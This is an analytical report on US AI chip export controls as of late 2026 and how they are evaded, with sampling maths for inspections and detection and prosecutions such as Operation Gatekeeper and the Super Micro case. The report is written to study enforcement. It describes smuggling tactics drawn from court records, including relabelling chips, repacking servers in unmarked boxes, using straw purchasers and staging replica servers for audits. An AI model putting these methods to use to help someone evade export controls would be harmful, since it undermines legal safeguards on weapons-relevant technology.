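# How AI compute rules are evaded, and which enforcement mechanisms can detect it

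## What compute rules forbid and how they measure computing power

A compute rule is a law or agreement that limits who may have or use AI computing power, how much of it, or for what purpose. The most developed compute rules are the US export controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Researchers have also proposed international agreements that would cap the largest AI training runs, but none is in force. A party can evade either kind of rule by getting or using forbidden computing power while appearing to comply or staying undetected. The ways to evade a rule depend on what it forbids and the unit it uses to measure computing power.

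### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI training and inference, most of which consist of multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual point of reference, and a standard server holds eight of them. The largest models need far more than one server, so operators use fast networks to link thousands of chips into a cluster that works on a single problem.

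Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds the model data in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch, while the chips exchange results throughout. Inference runs the trained model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. One answer takes a few chips a few seconds, but a popular service can use as many chips as training did. The same hardware can do both, so an enforcer who knows only that a company owns 10,000 chips cannot tell whether they are being used for training or inference.

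Several companies are involved in making and supplying each chip. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD designs the circuits but owns no chip factory. A foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers, which are cut into pieces called dies. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips. A packager mounts the dies beside stacks of fast memory and tests the result. (US regulations call independent packagers OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test.) A server maker installs the finished chips in racks with power, cooling and networking. Distributors resell the servers, and data centre operators use them or rent them out by the hour.

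This chain is a large part of why lawmakers chose to control chips. Data and code can be copied easily and sent across borders over a network, whereas a chip is a physical object with a serial number and a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. Only a few companies can make a good one, and a serious developer needs thousands. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified its revised controls on the grounds that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

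The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods produced abroad with US technology, which is how US law reaches a chip made by a Taiwanese foundry. A controlled foreign-made chip stays under US control even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

### Receiving chips, using them, and training with them

Under the older US export controls, a breach occurs when a chip reaches a country or company for which the exporter needed a licence and had none. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports to about 40 countries needed a licence before November 2026. Exports to any other country also needed one if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence, just as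 a sale to Shanghai did. To find a breach, an enforcer has to learn where the chip is and who its owner's ultimate parent is.

Limits on remote access cover computing power rented over the internet. The chips can stay in Malaysia with the company that lawfully bought them while a customer in China uses them. For years BIS treated such arrangements as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice in which the agency reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Knowing where the chips are does not help enforce these limits. The enforcer needs to know who the customer is, who owns it, and how much computing power it rents.

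The proposed international agreements would go further and forbid training runs above a certain size, even if every chip involved was in a permitted country and had an approved owner and user. The proposals usually state the limit as a total number of arithmetic operations, so a breach depends on how many chips ran, how fast, and for how long. An H100, for example, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-managed training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. If the cap were 10^25 operations, 758 H100s running at that rate would take about 386 days to reach it, and ten times as many would take 39. An inspector would therefore need to know what the chips had been doing over that period, as well as how many there were.

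### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP): the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In the regulation's terms this is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps times the bit length, because one such step counts as a multiplication and an addition. Chips often do shorter operations faster, and multiplying by the length stops a designer from changing the score merely by quoting a different format. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

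1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

At 16 bits the speed halves and the length doubles, so the score is the same. If scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. The newest US rule sets its threshold at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A customer crosses it with the 758th H100, which raises the total from 11,984,824 to 12,000,656. A National Law Review (2026) analysis of the rule makes the same conversion for other hardware. The H100-equivalents in the table below are its TPP figures divided by the TPP of one H100.

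| Hardware | TPP per unit | H100-equivalents | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 164 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 246 | 4 |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to that of one H100 chip. Researchers favour it because it lets them add up the computing power of different kinds of chips, but the total depends on which measure of performance they use. For example, the B300 rates higher than the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. If researchers compared only 8-bit speed, the two chips would each count as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

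Neither measure includes memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it about 40 per cent faster. This matters most for inference, because a model generating text must reread its parameters from memory for every word or word fragment, and the arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait.

TPP also ignores the links between chips. A thousand H100s on a fast network in one hall can train a large model together, but the same chips scattered over a hundred offices would struggle to do so by ordinary methods, even though their aggregate TPP is the same. BIS's October 2022 rule did test for links, covering a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China, with slower links but the same speed at AI arithmetic. In October 2023, BIS replaced the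 link test with TPP and a measure of TPP per area of silicon.

TPP also measures speed and doesn't account for how long chips are used. A customer who holds 758 H100s for an afternoon has the same total TPP as one who holds them for a year. TPP is calculated from the manufacturer's peak figures, which real workloads seldom approach.

### US law as of December 2026

The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. The October 2023 revision simplified the technical test, widened the list of countries, and extended the licence requirement to covered companies wherever they operate. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for those companies and for China itself, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave it strong reason to do otherwise. BIS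 then issued two further rules, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The second set out checks for foundries and packagers.

A rule printed in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January loosened one part of this system. BIS now reviews some applications to export chips to China and Macau case by case. The chip must score below 21,000 TPP and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit covers part of what TPP omits. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is less than 0.5% below the TPP limit, and the B200 exceeds it. The change covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from third countries, and sales to covered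 companies elsewhere, still face the presumption of denial.

The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them.
- The aggregate TPP sent to China and Macau stays at or below half of what US customers have received of the same product.
- No military, military-intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or have remote access to them.
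- The buyer describes its physical security and its procedures for checking customers, and the applicant names any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment and confirms the chips' specifications.

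Most of these are statements by parties with an interest in the sale. The laboratory test is a physical check done before the chips leave the country. It can reveal that a chip is more powerful than documented, but it cannot show where the chip is six months later. The rule relies on the buyer's own procedures, and any confirmation BIS chooses to seek, to establish the chip's later location.

The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the Remote Access Rule, which BIS announced on 15 November 2026. Following an executive order, its text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with drafting the rule.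 It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while BIS collects comments and may still be amended. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule has three parts. First, it requires a licence for chips bound for any foreign data centre that provides covered companies with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Second, it requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US. Third, it narrows the ways foundries and packagers can treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination, but BIS's own summary names only the five countries above.

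The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some models' parameters. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and it never did. The repeal removes the tiers and the control on parameters but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), dated 2 December, describes the Remote Access Rule as in force and reports no amendment. The rule's legal basis is less settled, since WilmerHale doubts that existing statute lets BIS regulate the provision of computing power as such, and a bill that would explicitly grant that power has not become law.

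### Evasion routes and enforcement mechanisms

The evasion routes are these:

- Smuggling moves controlled chips across a border without the required licence, usually under false papers.
- Diversion sends lawfully exported chips on to a place, owner or use that the authorities did not authorise.
- Ordering through a front company conceals from a foundry who is really behind the chips it manufactures.
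- Massing weaker chips means combining many processors that fall below a rule's threshold until together they do the work of controlled ones.
- An undeclared cluster is a group of linked AI chips that its owner should have reported and did not.
- Renting through a cloud provider gives a forbidden user the computing power of chips that stay with a lawful owner.
- Misstating a workload means giving a false account of what runs at a declared facility, a data centre whose location, chips and purpose the enforcing body already has on record.

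Five families of mechanism might catch them:

- On-chip mechanisms are functions in a chip's circuits or firmware that report on the chip or limit its use.
- Inspections send officials to a site to compare what is there with what the papers state.
- Customer checks by cloud providers, or know-your-customer checks (KYC), establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.
- Monitoring of sites looks for data centres, and for changes at known ones, through outside signs such as satellite images and electricity use.
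- Supply-chain checks follow chips through the records of foundries, packagers, server makers and distributors, and look for units that the records cannot account for.

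## What it means for a mechanism to detect evasion

A mechanism detects evasion when it gives the enforcer evidence that someone has broken or is breaking a compute rule. The evidence may fall well short of proof and may not point to anyone in particular. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets a stricter standard for verification, which must establish with high confidence whether a violation occurred. In practice, an enforcer usually meets that standard in stages, starting with a discrepancy and investigating it.

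### Detection, prevention, attribution and deterrence

An exporter prevents a breach when it looks into a buyer's ownership, finds a Chinese parent company and refuses the order. The same check doesn't show what an approved buyer does with the chips a year later, so Avellar and Grunewald treat customer checks by exporters as screening before the sale rather than monitoring afterwards.

Attribution establishes who committed the breach and where the chips went. It can lag far behind detection, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. According to press reports collected in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling estimate by the research group Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in a warehouse or with another lawful owner, and Epoch AI's low estimate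 of how many chips Megaspeed diverted is zero.

One way to avoid this problem is to assign responsibility by rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip, no matter who took it. US law is more lenient. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens to chips once a reseller has them, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them.

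Deterrence keeps a would-be smuggler from trying to evade the rules. It works if the punishment he expects outweighs the profit, which depends on how often the authorities detect breaches and what they do after detecting one.

### Questions to ask of each mechanism

Five questions make it possible to compare mechanisms as different as a satellite and a customer questionnaire.

- What does it observe? It may be a transaction, a chip, a building, a customer or a workload.
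- Whose cooperation does it need? A satellite needs nobody's. An inspector needs access to the building, and in many countries the host government's consent as well. Timing a chip's replies to distant servers requires the manufacturer to supply the software and the owner to keep the chip connected.
- How soon does it give a result? Reply timing works almost at once, but only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it misses a diversion in transit. A late result still has some value, because catching a repeat offender can expose his earlier deals.
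- How often does it err? It can miss a real breach or raise an alarm over lawful conduct. It can also settle nothing: BIS rates an end-use check, a visit by officials to see how a buyer is using exported goods, as "unverified" if the buyer refuses access or the officer cannot find the buyer.
- How small a violation can it see? Outside signs that give away a very large data centre fade as the facility shrinks.

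Published answers to the fourth question are mostly expert opinion. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections, reply timing and short-notice requests to return a chip as highly effective, and checks of export documents as weak. They considered three opponents: well-funded groups linked to a state, companies buying through shells, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. They say the ratings are their own judgement and are not based on empirical tests.

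### Three ways a control regime can fail

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime, a set of facilities where inspectors and instruments monitor the chips. Enforcement then has three tasks: keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, finding the unmonitored capacity that already exists, and preventing misuse of monitored capacity. They sort proposed policies by these tasks, and evasion routes can likewise be sorted by the task each one defeats.

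| Task | When it succeeds | Evasion routes that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop chips entering unmonitored hands | All new chips above the threshold go to monitored facilities | Smuggling; diversion before installation; ordering through a front company; renting from a provider outside the regime |
| Find hidden capacity | Enforcers find all existing capacity above the threshold and bring it under monitoring | Undeclared clusters; clusters of weaker chips that nobody tracks |
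| Stop misuse of monitored capacity | No monitored facility breaks the rule | Misstated workloads; renting from a provider inside the regime; removing chips from a monitored site |

Two of the routes don't fit neatly into the scheme. Cloud rental appears twice because the enforcer's position depends on the provider. Koopmanschap and Barten list customer checks as a safeguard on monitored capacity, but their controls on acquiring chips include limits on cloud access for countries outside an agreement. Massing weaker chips is only partly covered because Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors for later research.

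The tasks also depend on one another. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, enforcers would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search is the task most likely to fail as violations require less computing power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, for similar reasons. They argue that the supply chain is narrow, whereas better distributed training methods could let many modest sites act as one large one.

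US export controls include no control regime in this sense. A few approved foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but most lawfully exported chips go to buildings that no enforcer monitors. BIS may be unable to tell a diverted chip from one in the right place until somebody checks.

### How many random checks are enough

Random checks can reveal large-scale diversion without anyone having to examine every chip. Suppose a register lists every exported chip and a fraction *f* of them are missing. A check on one chip picked at random finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them find nothing wrong with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

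1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. When the stock is large, the number of checks needed depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
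| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 59 checks find the right chip in the right place, the enforcer can be fairly confident that less than 5 per cent of the stock is missing, but in a stock of a million, that could still be several thousand chips.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to export controls. It calculated that 229 checks would give 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster, out of a million. Keeping that confidence within any six-month period would take about 460 checks a year. The number of checks needed grows with the market, because the danger depends on the absolute number of chips smuggled. Ten thousand chips are 1 per cent of a million but only 0.1 per cent of ten million, and CNAS estimated that the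 larger stock would need about 5,000 checks a year.

A site visit can reveal more than a check on one chip, because an inspector can count the servers as well as examine a few of them. Aarne and Grunewald (2026) propose in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers hire accredited private inspectors. They estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more visits to the larger sites, would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price.

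The number of checks needed is small. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025. If the same share of chips in a complete register had gone missing, 99 random checks would very probably have revealed at least one missing chip. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all kinds of goods, by Aarne and Grunewald's count, but it lacks a complete register of chips and the random selection that the formula assumes.

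### What breaks the calculation

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how BIS specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to verify, based on risk. In fiscal year 2024, officers verified 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong, or 0.0097 per cent. This targeting may well catch more violators per visit than random selection. But it provides little information about the shipments nobody selected, and a smuggler who knows what raises suspicion can avoid it.

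Sampling can fail just as badly when inspectors cannot check every site. For example, if a stock of chips is spread evenly over 20 sites and one site has sold all its chips, 5 per cent of the stock is missing. Checking 59 chips drawn at random from the whole stock would then have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the sale. If the inspectors make all 59 checks at one site picked at random, the chance drops to 5 per cent, because only one site in 20 has missing chips. If the guilty site can keep inspectors out without penalty, the chance is zero however many chips they examine elsewhere.

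Advance notice gives an owner time to bring chips back or borrow replacements. A return request is meant to prevent this by requiring the owner to send a particular chip to a nearby US office within 24 to 48 hours. This works only if the owner can't retrieve the chip before the deadline, and CNAS assumes that shipping one out of China that quickly would be impractical or easy to notice. Asking for specific chips also helps against borrowing, because borrowed hardware would have the wrong serial numbers even if the total count were right. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections in which officials name a random sample of serial numbers and the operator has to produce those units.

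Copies are harder to deal with. US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped stage non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. An inspector who only read the stickers would have recorded every server as present. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming a sample by attestation, in which a working chip proves its identity by signing a message with a secret key stored inside it. But Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key can imitate the chip.

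The formula accounts for copies if *f* is replaced with *f* × *d*, where *d* is the chance that a check on a missing chip notices that it is missing. For example, if 5 per cent of the chips are gone and their copies fool inspectors nine times in ten, the 59 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, and raising that to 95 per cent takes 598 checks. If the copies are perfect, *d* is zero and no number of checks is enough.

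### Why most alarms can be false

A mechanism that rarely errs can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare among the things it examines. Suppose a system scans buildings for undeclared clusters, and 20,000 of the sites it scans are lawful. That figure is based on an estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts. For illustration, assume also that there are ten undeclared clusters and that the system flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of lawful sites. It would then raise nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and checking every flagged site would take two-thirds as many visits as the end-use checks BIS makes in a year.

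A second, independent test with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to 50 and keep about eight of the clusters, so roughly one flagged site in seven would have a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images of cooling equipment with records of electricity use, which they regard as independent. But the two may not be fully independent, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets are among their examples both of buildings with similar cooling equipment and of buildings with a similar steady demand for power. Such buildings could easily be flagged by both tests, and the second test would then remove fewer false alarms than this calculation assumes.

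Chip checks have the same problem when records are poor. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 controlled Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips a year because of faults. If owners failed to report a year of such replacements, CNAS's 229 checks would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing even if none had been smuggled. A single failed check should therefore lead to an inquiry into the owner's maintenance records before anyone alleges a crime.

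### When the risk of being caught outweighs the gain

For a smuggler who cares only about money, evasion stops being worthwhile once the chance of a penalty times its size exceeds the profit. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a broker buys servers for $10 million, resells them for $17.5 million, and keeps the $7.5 million profit even if he gets caught later. If the chance of a penalty is 25 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $30 million to deter him. At 10 per cent it has to exceed $75 million, and at 80 per cent about $9.4 million is enough.

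The 25 per cent is Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of diverted computing power that is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It is a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also overstates the risk to the broker, because many detected breaches bring no penalty. If only half of detected breaches were penalised, his chance of being penalised would fall to 12.5 per cent and the penalty needed would double to $60 million.

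The Inspector General's audit found failures of this kind. Of 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in BIS's system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 of the other 76, specialists had failed to add Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to the watch list, and in five they had failed to open a preliminary investigation. BIS acted on the 13 only after the auditors raised them. Abroad, BIS can impose civil fines by itself, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to secure an indictment and extradition. Aarne and Grunewald report that Chinese smugglers fear US enforcement so little that they describe their work to American journalists.

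The calculation is different for a state-backed developer that wants to use the chips itself. It gains the models it can train, which may be worth far more than a resale margin, and it may never have to pay a US fine. Detection can still deter the brokers who supply it by raising their costs. If the broker in the example had to spend $3 million on replica servers and extra shell companies, his profit would shrink to $4.5 million, and a 25 per cent chance of a penalty of just over $18 million would be enough to deter him.

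## Smuggling and diversion after export

Smuggling and diversion can both put controlled chips in a Chinese data centre, but diversion starts with a lawful export, so the breach happens later and different people have a chance to notice it. A seller or customs officer can catch a lie told at the first export. But a buyer who decides to resell the chips a year later may have been truthful at the time of sale, and the resale will go undetected unless someone is still tracking the chips.

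If a dealer in California tells a manufacturer that 100 servers are for a data centre in Malaysia, but has already promised them to a buyer in Shenzhen, he is smuggling. This is true even if exports to Malaysia need no licence, because US regulations treat goods that only pass through a country as exports to their final destination. If the Malaysian data centre is genuine, uses the servers for a year and then sells them to Shenzhen without a licence, that is diversion. The terms overlap because the resale also sends the servers across a border without a licence, and the only difference is that the first export was lawful.

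Chips can be diverted without being moved. If the Malaysian owner sells its servers to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company, the sale needs a licence, but no customs officer will see it. If the Chinese company buys the Malaysian owner instead, the name on the invoice stays the same, and only a check on the owner's ultimate parent would reveal the change.

The hardest case is a client in China who rents the servers over the internet. The Remote Access Rule now requires a licence for such rentals above a threshold. The National Law Review notes that this requirement can begin to apply long after the chips are delivered, when a data centre changes how it uses them.

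### Three prosecutions and what exposed them

US prosecutors often say "divert" for schemes that count as smuggling under these definitions. Operation Gatekeeper is one of the better-established cases because part of it ended in guilty pleas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used falsified shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

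Prosecutors charged two other men, but the allegations against them are still unproven. Prosecutors allege that the network bought chips through straw purchasers, who told sellers that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a fake company, SANDKYAN, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

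The Wire China reports that BIS agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments at Atlanta in February 2025. He switched to a warehouse network near New York, and the exports and attempted exports continued until May. An end-use check abroad could not have exposed the scheme sooner in cases where the sellers believed the chips were staying in the United States. A register that covered domestic resales might have exposed it sooner, because an inspector could have asked the straw purchasers to show their chips. The transfers from China also gave Hsu's bank grounds for suspicion.

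In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over a much larger alleged scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The accused are a co-founder of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* identifies the server maker as Super Micro and reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The three allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

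The defendants allegedly staged thousands of the replica servers described earlier for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. In its announcement, the Justice Department did not say what first alerted investigators.

An inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching on a few at random, since none of them worked. The inspector could also have asked where the company planned to run the servers. In the October 2026 case described below, 27 servers with H100s cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 8,900 servers, which would need about 90 megawatts if each drew 10 kilowatts. The actual models and prices may have differed, but a genuine buyer on this scale would have had a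 large data centre and an electricity contract to show. Servers still boxed in a rented warehouse months after delivery were also a warning sign.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer dealer near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China. According to the indictment, as reported in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), the dealer, EarthMade Computer, bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. The indictment also says that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

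Lui allegedly shipped the 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China. That admission is the earliest sign in Kovar's account that the diversion had been discovered, though it may not have started the US inquiry. The payments could have raised suspicion sooner, because a shipping company has little use for hundreds of AI servers, and anyone who saw it paying for them had reason to ask who would run them. A visit to the named buyer in 2024 might also have found the servers missing two years before the arrest.

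Singapore's police learned of a similar case from an anonymous tip. According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, they raided 22 locations in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and the minister responsible did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls, but the suppliers had asked for statements about the end user. Although a signed statement is weak evidence of where a server is, lying in one can be an offence under local law.

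### Following chips through the supply chain

Supply-chain checks begin with sales records. The chip designer knows which server makers it supplied, each server maker knows its distributors, and each distributor should know its customers. An investigator can start with a suspicious buyer and work back through its suppliers' records, or start with a chip found in China and work forward from its first sale. Both methods fail if they reach a distributor that keeps poor records or lies.

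Serial numbers connect those records to individual machines. A serial number on a sticker is easy to remove, as the relabelling in Gatekeeper and the Super Micro allegations suggest. A number stored in the electronics is harder to change, but someone has to power up the machine to read it. Either kind helps only if the enforcer has a list of which numbers went to whom.

Exporters also have to look for red flags, warning signs that a buyer may not be what it claims, and BIS expects them to resolve any they find before shipping. Under the Remote Access Rule, for example, a data centre that cannot or will not give enough information about its customers raises a red flag. Experienced smugglers know what sellers look for. According to court records described by Fortune (2026), a man drafted a pitch in 2024 seeking buyers for Nvidia chips and people to act as a front for customers in China. Within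 half an hour, his business partner allegedly told him to delete every mention of China.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends stricter controls on intermediaries. The US government would certify distributors, require exporters to use approved logistics companies, and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. An approved carrier would have been less likely to put servers in unmarked boxes. But certification depends on honest staff, and the Super Micro indictment accuses senior people at the manufacturer itself.

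Investigators can also hide a tracker in a shipment before it leaves the seller. Unlike a later inspection, a tracker shows the route while the goods are moving, and it may lead investigators to the final buyer. A tracker in the packaging is lost when someone repacks the servers. One inside the machine lasts longer, until smugglers find it or its battery dies. Trackers suit a few suspicious shipments better than a whole market. Ping-based location checks, which the proposed Chip Security Act would promote, are meant to work on a larger scale.

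### How end-use checks work

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. Before it grants a licence, it may check that the buyer is genuine and that the application is accurate. After delivery, it may check that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised. CNAS put the total for 2021 at about 1,000 checks across all kinds of goods, with about nine-tenths of the checks made after delivery. The annual total has since risen to about 1,500.

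BIS can check a buyer before a sale only if someone has applied for a licence. Until November 2026, a locally owned company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could buy AI chips without a licence application, so the exporter's own screening was often the only check before shipment. BIS could visit the buyer later only if it selected that buyer for a visit and the host government agreed.

Staff and money limit the number of visits. CNAS found in 2023 that BIS's core budget for export controls had grown only about 2.5 per cent since 2020 after inflation, although its duties had expanded considerably. For a programme that would ask owners to send in chips for inspection, CNAS budgeted three central staff and one person in each of 30 offices abroad. It estimated that these 33 people could inspect up to 30,000 chips a year, at about ten minutes a chip, for less than $12 million. CNAS was optimistic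 about owners' willingness to dismantle working servers, but its estimate shows that an enforcer can save a lot of labour by having chips sent in instead of visiting each site.

CNAS also suggested that countries such as Malaysia and Singapore run their own checks with American training. In November 2026, however, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government and the United States were working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement in Singapore (The Business Times, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

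### Megaspeed and the limits of a visit

Officials visited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider whose Nvidia chip counts were inconsistent. No court has found that the company broke any rule, and it says it complies with US export controls.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a timeline of their investigation that the US Commerce and Justice Departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in their statement.

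A week later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say any diversion occurred. The listing came 17 months after the visit. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell had already accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

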